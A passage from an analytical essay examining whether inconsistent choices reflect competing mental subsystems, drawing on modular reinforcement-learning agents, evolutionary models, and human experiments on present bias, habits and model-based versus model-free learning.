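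The fast and slow systems that many psychologists attribute to people could be another division of work. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) find that the best number of systems for a decision-maker depends on how much the environment varies and how hard it is to decide which system to use.

To see why, suppose a right answer earns 20 points and each second of thought subtracts 1. Half of all problems are easy and half are hard. A fast system takes 1 second per problem and solves every easy problem but only half of the hard ones. A slow system takes 9 seconds and solves them all. The table gives the average score for each arrangement, ignoring any time spent choosing between systems.

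| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast system only** | 19 | 9 | 14 |
| **Slow system only** | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **Fast for easy, slow for hard** | 19 | 11 | 15 |

Having both systems is worth 1 more than having the fast one alone, so it is better only if telling easy problems from hard ones takes less than a second. The fast system alone would be best if every problem were easy, and the slow one alone if they were all hard. A third system of medium speed would also have to save more time than it added to the choice between systems.

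In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), Milli and co-authors studied the same question in a single choice between two alternatives and in planning under uncertainty. They found that when two systems are best, one is fast but error-prone and the other is slow but accurate. These systems resemble the dieter's impulsive and deliberate subsystems, but both are meant to reach the same answer. Someone who mistakes a hard problem for an easy one may give a quick answer that she would reject on reflection, even though her aims have not changed. The dieter, however, can still want the cake at nine in the evening after long reflection.

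### A backup against harmful mutations

A brain also has to keep working when its genes contain errors. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two three-module designs. In the modular design, two advisory modules recommend actions, and a selecting module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action. The advisers are not directly connected to each other. In the unitary design, all three modules are connected and produce one response together.

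Suppose we measure actions by their distance from the best one, and every module begins at 0. If a mutation moves one adviser to 4, the selector is still at 0 and picks the other adviser's recommendation of 0. If the mutation moves the selector to 3 instead, both advisers still recommend 0. It takes at least two mutations to do harm. For example, with one adviser at 4 and the selector at 3, the selector picks 4, because 4 is closer to 3 than 0 is. In the unitary design, any single mutation changes the action.

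In the model, agents survive less often and have fewer offspring as they accumulate mutations that affect their behaviour. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a population with the modular design eventually grows faster than one with the unitary design, whatever their initial numbers and even if both designs use the same amount of energy.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every mutation harms the unitary design while some leave the modular design unharmed. Given that assumption, it is not surprising that the modular design does better. Bisin and Iantchev defend the idea that a mutation can affect one brain region alone, and mention synaesthesia, a heritable condition in which some brain regions have extra connections. This gives a reason to think that damage can be local, but not that a highly connected brain couldn't tolerate it. A unitary design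 with spare connections might be just as robust as the modular one.

The advantage may also be very small. Suppose one birth in 10,000 carries a new harmful mutation and the designs are otherwise equal. Unmutated unitary agents will still leave 99.99 per cent as many unmutated descendants as they would without mutations, so the modular population can outgrow theirs by only about 0.01 per cent per generation. Natural selection can act on such a difference given enough time. After 10,000 generations, the modular population could have grown up to 2.7 times as large relative to the unitary one as it was at the start.

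Bisin and Iantchev see their results as an evolutionary justification for models with a planner and doers, but a planner and a doer care about different things from the start, while the two advisers begin with the same recommendation. A co-pilot makes an aeroplane safer because either pilot can take over if the other is ill, but that is not a reason to choose two pilots who want to land in different cities.

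### When the environment changes

The unitary design has a better chance if the environment changes. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the environment switches between two states, that only the unitary design detects the change and responds, and that the modular design uses less energy.

Suppose the environment switches between two states every generation. A unitary agent has 1.02 offspring on average in both states. A modular agent has 1.05 in the state it is suited to, but fewer in the other because it misses the change. Over two generations, the unitary population grows by a factor of 1.02² ≈ 1.040. The modular population would grow by a factor of 1.05² ≈ 1.103 if missing the change did no harm, so it grows faster than the unitary population as long as missing the change reduces its offspring in the second state by less than about 5.6 per cent.

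In the paper, precision is the ability to respond differently to slightly different environments. The modular population grows faster than the unitary one if its precision is above a critical value, and more slowly if its precision is low enough. The critical value depends on how much energy the modular design saves and how much it protects against mutations.

Conflict between modules becomes useful in this setting, although mainly to the population. In a numerical example with a stable environment, 63 per cent of agents had modules with conflicting reference actions, but almost all agents still chose the best action. When the environment switched every generation, 78 per cent had such conflicts, and between 45 and 90 per cent of agents in each generation failed to choose the best action. The variety among agents helped the population adapt, because some already suited the next state or needed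 only a few mutations to do so.

It is less clear that conflict between modules helped the agents that had it. Some agents had modules with the right policy for each of two states, but took an intermediate action that was wrong in both. They took this action every time, so they were consistent even though they were divided and badly adapted.

### Four needs and one body

In the models above, the parts of a divided agent share a purpose. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each part its own need. The simulated agent lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square. It has an internal level for each resource, much as an animal has levels of water and sugar. The levels start at 0.5, and the agent should raise them to 5 and keep them there.

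On each step, the agent moves one square, gains whatever resources it finds there and loses 0.004 from every level. A level that begins at 5 reaches zero after 1,250 steps if it isn't replenished. The resources never run out, but staying in one corner lets the other three levels fall. The agent sees its own levels and the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. It has one life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels are falling.

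Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of agent that use Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the value of each move, including the later rewards it leads to. The single agent has one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates these values for all four needs together. Its reward is the reduction in an overall drive, which grows as the levels move away from 5. The modular agent has four networks. Each receives the same information as the single agent but gets a reward for only one need. The modular agent adds up the four networks' values for each move and takes the move with the highest total.

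To make the comparison fair, they gave each agent about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, the same learning rate and the same amount of memory. They also gave both agents the discount factor at which the single agent did best, which, if anything, favoured the single agent.

The modular agent needed less exploration than the single agent. An agent that always takes the move that currently looks best may never discover a better one, so programmers usually make it move at random at first. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over periods ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single agent did better with longer periods, but the length made little difference to the modular agent, which did at least as well as the best single agents even with a period of one step.

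They suggest that conflict between the networks made the agent explore. When thirst is the strongest need, for instance, the network for water leads the agent to places that the network for food would not have chosen, and the network for food learns what is there. When both agents had a random period of 5,000 steps, the modular agent also settled near the target levels sooner than the single agent, which overshot them.

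Finally, at step 15,000, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels near 5, but the single agent's other levels moved away from 5 and did not clearly recover.

### Equal networks with unequal objectives

The experiment held the size of the networks fixed, but not the objective. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from 5, the single agent tries to reduce

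√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

while the networks in the modular agent each try to reduce the square of one distance. Suppose two levels are 3 and 4 below their targets and the others are on target. The single agent's drive is √(81 + 256), or about 18.4, whereas the modules' drives add up to 9 + 16 = 25.

A difference in scale wouldn't matter by itself, but the two formulas can also rank situations differently. Suppose the agent has deficits of 3 and 4, and can gain either 2 units towards the smaller, leaving 1 and 4, or 1 unit towards the larger, leaving 3 and 3. The table scores both outcomes by each agent's formula and by the sum of the distances, which Dulberg and colleagues used to measure performance. Lower is better in every column.

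| Remaining deficits | Single agent's drive | Sum of the modules' drives | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 4** | 16.0 | 17 | 5 |
| **3 and 3** | 12.7 | 18 | 6 |

The single agent prefers deficits of 3 and 3 to deficits of 1 and 4, while the modules' total and the performance measure both rank 1 and 4 as better. More generally, the single agent gives more priority to the largest deficit than the modular agent does, and the performance measure gives it no extra weight. The single agent was therefore learning an objective that differed more from the performance measure than the modular agent's did.

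This matters most in the robustness test. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Before that level was fixed, if another level was 1 away from its target and the rest were on target, correcting it reduced the single agent's drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. Afterwards, the same correction reduced the drive from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. In the modular agent, the module for the corrected level would still have received a reward of 1.

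Dulberg and colleagues point out that the fixed level itself contributes no reward because it cannot change. But if it stayed in the single agent's formula, as their equations imply, it also removed nearly all the reward for meeting the other three needs. This could explain why the single agent failed to recover, even if a modular design is no more robust. Rewarding the single agent for reducing the sum of the squared distances would solve the problem. Both designs would then have the same overall objective, and the fixed level would not affect the other rewards.

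The exploration result is more convincing because it didn't involve a fixed level, but the two agents still had different objectives and received different amounts of information. The modular agent got four rewards on each step, one for each need, so it could learn which need a move had served. The single agent got only one number for all four. A single network with a separate output for each need could use the same four rewards, and comparing it with the modular agent would help show whether the advantage came from separate networks or from more detailed feedback.

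### Adding up separate forecasts

Dulberg and colleagues add up the modules' values, a method they took from a 2003 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars. Even when the objectives match, this doesn't always produce the decisions of a good single agent. Whether it does depends on what each module assumes about the agent's later moves.

Suppose the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the separate needs, and each module accurately forecasts its own future reward, assuming the whole agent keeps choosing as it does now. Adding these forecasts gives the correct forecast for the total, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the agent switches to any move with a higher total, updates the forecasts and repeats until no move is better, it will reach the best policy for the total reward, as an ideal single evaluator would.

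Ordinary Q-learning instead evaluates a move as if the learner will afterwards choose whatever is best by its own estimates. This assumption is correct for a single agent that does so, but a module may lose the next decision to other modules. Dulberg and colleagues trained every network with the standard method for deep Q-networks, which makes the same assumption.

For example, suppose an agent has a packed lunch worth 6 to its hunger module and 6 to its thirst module. It can give up the lunch and go to a junction, where one path leads to a restaurant worth 10 for hunger and another to a spring worth 10 for thirst. It has time for only one. Each module values the junction at 10, because the hunger module's estimate assumes the agent will go to the restaurant and the thirst module's assumes it will go to the spring. Their total of 20 is more than the lunch's 12, so the agent gives up the lunch.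 At the junction, it finds that either path is worth only 10.

A trader could run a money pump on this agent. The agent would pay 7 to exchange the lunch for a place at the junction, because 20 − 7 is more than 12. Once there, it would pay 1 to get the lunch back, because 12 − 1 is more than 10. More experience of junctions wouldn't necessarily help, because each module would keep learning what it could get if it were in control.

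The committee with fixed weights avoided contradictions because its members scored the proposals directly. Here the members score each move by forecasting what will happen next, and their forecasts can't all come true. An agent that adds scores with fixed weights is therefore consistent over time only if its members also agree about what it will do later.

This problem was probably less serious in Dulberg's experiment because the discount factor was 0.5. A reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its full value (0.5¹⁰), so mistaken forecasts about the distant future had little effect. The low discount factor also gave both agents little reason to plan a trip from one corner to another, where one might expect a single evaluator to have an advantage.

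### Performing well and choosing consistently

Dulberg and colleagues scored their agents by the average distance of the levels from their targets during the second half of the run. An agent that learned to stay in one corner permanently would score badly, even though its choices would be consistent. The modular agent could score well and still be vulnerable to the trader at the junction.

Better performance may require some inconsistency. Glimcher (2022) argues in *Efficiently irrational* that inconsistent choices by humans and animals reflect an optimal trade-off. Representing the values of options more precisely may make choices more consistent, but it takes significant metabolic energy.

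Suppose a person gains 1 by choosing the better of two options, and her brain picks it 80 per cent of the time. A more precise brain would pick it 90 per cent of the time, gaining her an extra 0.1 per choice. Its choices would also be more consistent, forming cycles in 9 per cent of rounds of three paired choices instead of 16 per cent. But if it uses extra energy worth 0.2 per choice, she is better off with the less precise brain, despite the extra cycles. She may have only one evaluator, like the noisy maximiser.

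Testing whether Dulberg's agents are consistent would require a different experiment. After training, researchers could stop both agents from learning or moving at random, and record how often each one sets out for a corner and turns back before it gets there. The levels fall at a known rate and the resources stay where they are, so an agent that could plan the whole trip would have little reason to turn back. Going to the water on one occasion and to the food on another would not be enough to show inconsistency, because the agent's levels may have changed in between. The discount factor is low, so researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with agents that give more weight to distant rewards.

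Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a more complex arbiter might use the modules better than a simple sum does. This arbiter could be another learning agent that adjusts the weight of each need as circumstances change. If the weights depended only on the four levels, the agent's priorities would still follow a fixed rule. If the weights also depended on which resource was in view, the agent might stop for food on its way to water, even though it had already taken its hunger into account when it set out.

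## Choice experiments on human consistency

A researcher could detect inconsistency in a simulated agent by recording the trips it starts and abandons. Economists look for similar inconsistency in people. They either give someone many small decisions in one sitting and check whether a single utility function could produce them all, or ask the same question on two dates and check whether the person has changed her mind.

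### Dividing tokens between two accounts

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave people a task that produces data like the shopping records in Afriat's test. In each of 25 rounds, subjects divided a budget between tokens in a blue account and tokens in a red one, and chance decided which account paid out. The computer picked a new budget at random for each round, so blue tokens could be cheap in one round and expensive in the next. According to the appendix, a budget could always buy at least 50 tokens of one colour and never more than 100 of either.

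Suppose a woman's budget in one round would buy 100 blue tokens, 50 red tokens or a mixture. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In a second round the prices are swapped, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. Her second mixture would have used only 80 per cent of her first budget (40/100 + 20/50), and her first mixture only 80 per cent of her second budget. Like the shopper with the apples and loaves, she has revealed a strict preference for each mixture over the other.

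The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Each of the woman's budgets, cut to 80 per cent, would only just buy the other mixture, so neither choice would reveal a strict preference, and her index is 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. If the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, 40 blue and 20 red is as good as 20 blue and 40 red, so 80 per cent of the woman's first budget would have bought something as good as what she chose, and she wasted the rest.

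The index is based on the smallest cut in the budgets that would remove a contradiction. If she had taken 34 blue and 32 red in the second round, that mixture would have used 98 per cent of her first budget. Cutting the budgets by slightly more than 2 per cent would have made it unaffordable, and her index would have been 0.98. When there are several contradictions, the most serious one determines the score, so one careless round can lower the score of someone whose other 24 choices are consistent with one another.

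The subjects came from 1,182 households in the Netherlands, according to a blog post about the research, *Who is rational?* (2011). Scores varied a great deal. In the working paper, Choi and colleagues report higher scores among men, the young, and people with high incomes and more education. They also found that a person whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for current income, education and family structure. This changed little when they also allowed for past income, tolerance of risk and the results of a personality test.

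People who are careful with small gambles may also be careful with their savings, which would explain the association. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, because people with investments get more practice at weighing risks against each other.

### A perfect score without a single goal

A perfect score of 1 doesn't show that a person has one goal, because a committee that chose by adding up its members' ratings with fixed weights would also score 1.

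A person can also pass the test twice with different goals. Suppose the dieter does 25 rounds at breakfast and always buys equal numbers of blue and red tokens. At nine in the evening she does 25 more and always spends everything on the cheaper colour. She scores 1 in both sessions. Her two sets of choices would contradict each other if a researcher combined them, but a single-session experiment would not reveal this.

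A person can also get a perfect score while choosing badly. Someone who spends every budget on blue tokens scores 1, because her choices are consistent with caring only about blue. If both accounts are equally likely to pay out, she would do better to switch to red whenever red is cheaper.

### Asking again four weeks later

The usual test for present bias also takes place on a single day. A student says how much she would need next week to give up $100 today, and how much in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. If she asks for $106 in the first case and $102 in the second, researchers often infer that she will change her mind when week 4 arrives. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) tested this inference by asking again four weeks later.

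His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting money later required no extra trip. They chose between $100 and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices for a tenth of the money. In the main experiment, the students knew that they would choose again in week 4, and that the old and new choices about weeks 4 and 5 were equally likely to count.

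Choices made on a single day can make a consistent student look inconsistent, or the reverse. The student who asks for $106 today may not trust the experimenter yet. If she still asks for $102 in week 4, she has kept to her plan. Another student might ask for $102 in both cases on the first day, then $106 in week 4 because she is short of cash. She has changed her mind, but the usual test would not detect it.

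Halevy repeated the experiment with a second group, who chose again after five weeks and did not know in advance that they would be asked the same questions. The table compares what students planned on the first day with what they did later.

| | Main experiment | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | 56 | 25 |
| **Less patient than planned** | 37 | 22 |
| **More patient than planned** | 24 | 12 |
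| **All students** | 117 | 59 |

In the main group, 48 per cent were consistent, as were 42 per cent of the second group. If we ignore differences of a dollar, these figures rise to 60 and 56 per cent. Only three of the 117 students showed the textbook form of present bias, in which a person is more impatient about immediate rewards than about later ones and stays that way from one date to the next.

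Most of the students who changed their minds became less patient, but Halevy points out that the share who did so did not differ significantly from half in either group. The groups are small, though. Across both, 59 of the 95 students who changed their minds became less patient. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 40, so there probably was some shift towards the present.

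Shortage of cash might explain why students became less patient than they had planned. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one of the $100 lists, and 18 of them became less patient than planned. Without these 25, only 19 of the 41 students who changed their minds moved towards the present. But someone with a very strong present bias would also take every immediate payment, so leaving these students out may remove the people the experiment was designed to detect.

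### Money and unpleasant work

Money isn't ideal for studying temptation, because people who receive it today don't have to spend it today. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore compared choices about money with choices about tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and promised each $100 at the end. The work consisted of copying blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute.

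In week 1, the subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. At some rates, each task in week 2 saved them one and a half tasks in week 3, and at others it saved only half a task. In week 2 they faced the same decisions again, but now the earlier work was due that day. One decision, picked at random, determined what they had to do. The experimenters made everyone complete ten tasks of each kind before choosing, so that they would remember how dull the work was.

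The main analysis covers 80 people. In week 1 they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but when week 2 came they assigned only 24.1. They put off about two and a half tasks, or a little over two minutes' work.

Augenblick and his co-authors estimated a present-bias factor of 0.888 for work, where 1 means no bias. Given their estimate of how quickly the work became more unpleasant, a person who had planned to do 25 tasks in each of two weeks would do about 21 or 22 in the first week when it came. For money, they estimated 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only those with a three-week delay, which did not differ significantly from 1. Their published article, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), also reports very little inconsistency over money.

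Subjects were biased in opposite directions, which the averages obscure. In choices about work, 56 per cent of subjects were biased towards the present and 29 per cent towards the future. In choices about money, the figures were 33 and 17 per cent.

Halevy doubts that the comparison isolates the effect of immediacy. Subjects made their first work decisions in the laboratory and their later ones online. The later decisions were also nine times as likely to count, and people may divide tasks differently when the chances differ. Augenblick and colleagues ran a replication with equal chances, and Halevy notes that the change in plans was significant there only at high interest rates.

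Another part of the experiment makes the result harder to dismiss. In week 4, the subjects could choose whether their early or their late decisions would be nine times as likely to count in the next round of work. When the choice cost nothing, 47 of the 80 committed themselves by favouring their early decisions. That total could easily be due to chance, but these 47 had put off an average of 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 for the others. If the change of location or of the odds had caused people to put off work, those who put off most would have no obvious reason to want commitment.

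*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends the same kind of evidence for distinguishing temptation from uncertainty because, as Strotz noted, uncertainty makes people want to keep their options open. Augenblick's subjects showed little demand for commitment, however, and 91 per cent turned it down when it cost 25 cents. They may only have thought that a few minutes of Tetris weren't worth 25 cents.

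Present bias may be stronger outside the Berkeley experiment, where each decision had only a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the work was due and once when it was about to start. He found a much larger present bias when the decision was certain to take effect. This fits Fudenberg and Levine's proposal that resisting a temptation becomes disproportionately harder as its expected value grows.

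### Changes of mind in both directions

In both experiments, many people became more patient than they had planned, so neither looks like a pure case of present bias. Day-to-day variation in patience could explain this. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that an agent whose discounting varies randomly can produce the reversals that economists usually attribute to present bias.

Suppose that on half of all days a woman values tomorrow's reward as much as today's, and on the other half she values it at 60 per cent. When she plans ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so she uses the average, 80 per cent. Offered 60 on day 10 or 80 on day 11, she plans to wait, because 0.8 × 80 = 64. If day 10 turns out to be an impatient day, the 80 is worth only 48 to her and she takes the 60. Now suppose the earlier reward is 70. She plans to take it, but if day 10 is a patient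 day, she waits for the 80 instead. A constant present bias would never make her more patient than she had planned.

The number of people who became more patient therefore gives a rough estimate of the noise. If noise moves equal numbers in each direction, it could account for 24 of the 37 students in Halevy's main experiment who became less patient. That leaves 13, or 11 per cent of the group. The same subtraction leaves 17 per cent in his second group. In Augenblick's experiment it leaves 16 per cent for money and 27 per cent for work. These figures are crude, since some of those who became more patient may have had good reasons, such as an unexpected gift of money. But they suggest that much of the inconsistency over money is noise, and that noise leaves more unexplained for work.

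### Limited precision

A brain with limited precision could produce other kinds of inconsistency besides random variation. Glimcher distinguishes random errors from structured ones, which depend on the context in a repeatable way. He argues that a single evaluator can produce both, without competing selves.

In his model, the brain represents the value of an option relative to the other options and to what it expects to encounter. A simple version divides each option's value by the sum of all the options' values plus a constant. Suppose a woman values an apple at 10 and a pear at 9, and the constant is 1. The apple's signal is 10/20 = 0.50 and the pear's is 9/20 = 0.45. If we add a biscuit she values at 5, the signals fall to 10/25 = 0.40 and 9/25 = 0.36. The difference has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.04, so if the noise in the signals stays the same, she will pick the pear by mistake more often,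 even though she values the biscuit less than either fruit.

The model predicts more mistakes when there are more options, or when an unwanted option becomes more valuable. Glimcher reports good evidence for the effect of more options, but accepts that results on unwanted third options have been mixed. He also describes an experiment in which hungry people bid for 30 snacks. After 300 trials with only the snacks they valued least, they bid about 10 per cent more than before. Their bids returned to normal as they got used to the full range again, so different bids by the same person for the same snack don't necessarily indicate conflicting desires.

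This account doesn't extend easily to the dieter. In the example, the biscuit makes the apple and the pear harder to tell apart, but the apple's signal is always stronger. Glimcher acknowledges that the basic model cannot explain cases in which the context clearly reverses a preference. He suggests that versions with two stages, or with separate signals for each of an option's attributes, might explain them. A version that evaluated taste and health separately would be closer to the theories of competing subsystems that he wants to replace.

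### Difficult sums without any waiting

Another explanation for apparent impatience is that people find it hard to work out what a delayed reward is worth. Studies commonly find that people discount money steeply over short delays and much less steeply over long ones. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) found this pattern mostly in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and making the problems more complicated strengthened it.

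In their most striking test, reported in an earlier version of the work, Enke and colleagues asked people to value rewards that shrank through repeated discounting but were paid immediately. Nobody had to wait, so impatience could not explain their answers. People still showed the same anomalies, including intransitive choices and apparent present bias, and their errors in these problems strongly predicted their choices about real delays.

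A tendency to give cautious, middling answers could produce this pattern. Suppose $100 loses 10 per cent of its value at each step, so that it is worth $90 after one step and about $35 after ten. Someone unsure of the arithmetic might answer halfway between the correct value and $50, giving $70 and $42. She then appears to discount by 30 per cent for the first step and by only about 5 per cent for each later one, although the true loss was 10 per cent at every step.

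In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. We would expect this if they were unsure of the answer, since advice is less useful to someone who knows what she wants but can't resist taking the money early.

These results seriously weaken any argument for present bias that relies on how people value delayed money on one occasion. They do less to weaken evidence from experiments in which people make the same choice twice. Augenblick's subjects divided the same tasks at the same rates in weeks 1 and 2, so the calculations were about equally hard both times. Difficulty could explain why they divided the tasks badly, but not why they put off more work once it was due that day. Enke and his co-authors' *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023) examines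 which methods of estimating present bias are distorted by complexity.

### Which errors the data show

The explanations predict different patterns of error, though more than one of them may be true of the same person.

| Explanation | Changes of mind | What makes errors more common | Demand for commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited precision** | In both directions | Similar values, more options, a sudden change in the range of values | No particular reason for it |
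| **Difficulty** | No consistent direction if the sums are equally hard both times | Harder sums, even without a delay | Advice would help more |
| **Pull of immediate rewards** | Towards whatever is immediate | An immediate and certain consequence | Yes, if the person foresees the problem |

For money, the data mostly favour limited precision and difficulty as explanations of inconsistency. Around half of Halevy's students kept to their plans, some of the rest became more patient and others less, and Enke's subjects showed the supposed signs of present bias even when there was no delay. For unpleasant work, the shift towards the present, its link with commitment and Reddinger's result for certain consequences all suggest that the present has a real pull. The average present-bias parameter is 0.888, though, a much weaker bias than the 0.6 in Laibson's illustration.

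Such a pull need not come from a second subsystem, since the present-bias and dual-self models both allow for people who put off work and choose commitment. If a single impulsive subsystem drove choices about both work and money, we might expect people who put off work to be impatient about money too. Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two biases (−0.05). The correlation was a modest 0.24 when they used both rounds of work and classified each person only as present-biased or not. But if choices about money are mainly noise, the correlation would be low even among people with such a subsystem.

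## Brain and learning experiments on separate control systems

Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for separate systems more directly than choices about money and work allow. Psychologists have designed learning tasks in which two systems would respond differently to the same event, and neuroscientists have recorded brain activity while people choose.

### When the reward loses its value

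In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal first learns an action that earns a reward, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless, for example by pairing it with poison, and puts the animal back in front of the lever. Usually no food arrives during this test, so the animal can't learn anything new from pressing. If it was pressing to get the food, it should stop. If it carries on, psychologists classify the pressing as a habit, meaning that the lever triggers the response regardless of its outcome.

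*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of experiments in which animals given moderate training stopped responding for a reward once it was devalued, but animals given much more training kept responding. Like the dieter, the overtrained animal acts against its current interests, but it doesn't need a second goal to do so, because a habit in this sense has no goal.

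Researchers have struggled to show the same change in people. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until it no longer appealed. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing. Three other teams failed to reproduce this effect of practice, including de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), whose *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people.

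The other two teams noticed that most of their participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after only one day of practice, and suggested that the task produces habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they may have been saving it for later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed the keys because they were bored.

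To test this, Vázquez-Millán and his co-authors replaced the snacks with money. After one or three days of training, one of the two outcomes began to cost money instead of earning it. Among the 107 students in the main analysis, the amount of training made no difference, and most responded less for the outcome that now cost money. Habit-like responses were more common among students for whom the devaluation had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier experiments also linked apparent habits to weak devaluation.

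People seem to act on habit mainly when they have little time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but according to the current value of the outcome when they had longer to prepare. A woman who has changed the code on her front door may likewise type the old one when she is in a hurry. The experiments are good evidence that an action can come about in two ways, but they explain less about the dieter, who has several minutes to stop eating.

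### Winning by an unusual route

An experimenter can normally devalue a reward only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats a similar test throughout a session. On each trial, a player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. The player then chooses between two more symbols on that screen, and this second choice may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, but the chances of reaching each screen never change.

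Suppose a player chooses A, which rarely leads to the blue screen, but this time gets the blue screen and wins. A habit learner repeats choices that were rewarded, so it chooses A again. A planner knows that B leads to the blue screen more often, so it switches to B. Researchers call the habit learner's method model-free and the planner's model-based, because only the planner uses a model of where each choice is likely to lead.

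We can work out how strongly each method would favour A. In the learning rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, a new estimate equals

old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where α is the speed of learning and the term in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5, α is 0.4 and a win counts as 1. A win then raises an estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. In the simplest version, the habit learner applies this directly to A, so it values A at 0.7 and B at 0.5. The planner applies it to the blue symbol that won. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

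The table shows how far A leads B after a player has chosen A and won. The last row combines the two methods, with 61 per cent of the weight on the habit learner.

| | Won on the usual screen | Won on the unusual screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Habit learner** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Planner** | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| **Mixture** | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The mixture leans towards A in both cases, but less strongly when the win came by the unusual route. Daw and colleagues found this kind of pattern in 17 people who each played about 200 trials. On average, players tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, and the strength of this tendency depended on the route to the win. The median weight was 61 per cent for the habit learner and 39 per cent for the planner. The effect of winning was positive in 14 of the 17 players, but the influence of the route was positive in only 10.

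This mixture combines two methods that share the aim of winning money. The habit learner and the planner differ only in their estimates of which symbol is more likely to win it. Daw and his co-authors also assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout the session. On that assumption, adding the two estimates gives each symbol a single score, much as the committee with fixed weights gives each proposal a single total.

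They also scanned the players with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They focused on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain where activity tends to follow reward prediction errors. A mixture of the habit learner's and the planner's estimates fitted this activity better than the habit learner's estimates alone, although the standard theory predicted that the activity would reflect only the habit learner. The planner's share tended to be larger in people whose choices showed more planning.

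That makes it harder to assign the two methods to separate places in the brain. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner might train the habit learner, which could then repeat the planner's recommendations without further planning. They also warn that the fMRI signal in the striatum probably combines activity from several sources, so a mixed signal doesn't prove that the same neurons perform both calculations.

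### Other explanations for the mixture

A low weight on planning may mean that planning wasn't worth the effort. If the best pink symbol wins 60 per cent of the time and the best blue one 50 per cent, choosing A wins 57 per cent of the time and choosing B 53 per cent. Daw's players received 20 pence for each win, so choosing A instead of B would earn them less than a penny extra per trial on average. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes this weak incentive and includes data from a newer version of the task in which planning earns more. A single decision-maker who saves effort when little is at stake could look like a mixture of two systems, just as it can be efficient to answer easy problems quickly and hard ones slowly.

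*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises another possibility. A player who chooses A, then the left-hand symbol, and wins might repeat the whole sequence as a single unit. She would then choose A again without having learned a value for A by itself.

The task also works only if players believe what the experimenter told them. Suppose a player suspects that the chances of reaching each screen change over time. If A leads to the blue screen and she wins there, she may choose A again because she thinks it now leads to blue more often. She is planning with a mistaken model, but the analysis will count her choice as evidence of habit. The students who misunderstood the devaluation instructions posed a similar problem.

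Interfering with the brain can distinguish the two methods more convincingly than observing choices can. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment in which mice did a similar sequential task while researchers used light to control neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The mice needed this region to update a planning strategy but not to repeat rewarded actions. If both methods used exactly the same machinery, disrupting one should disrupt the other, so this is good evidence that the machinery is partly separate, at least in mice, although both methods were used to get the same reward.

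### Money now and money later

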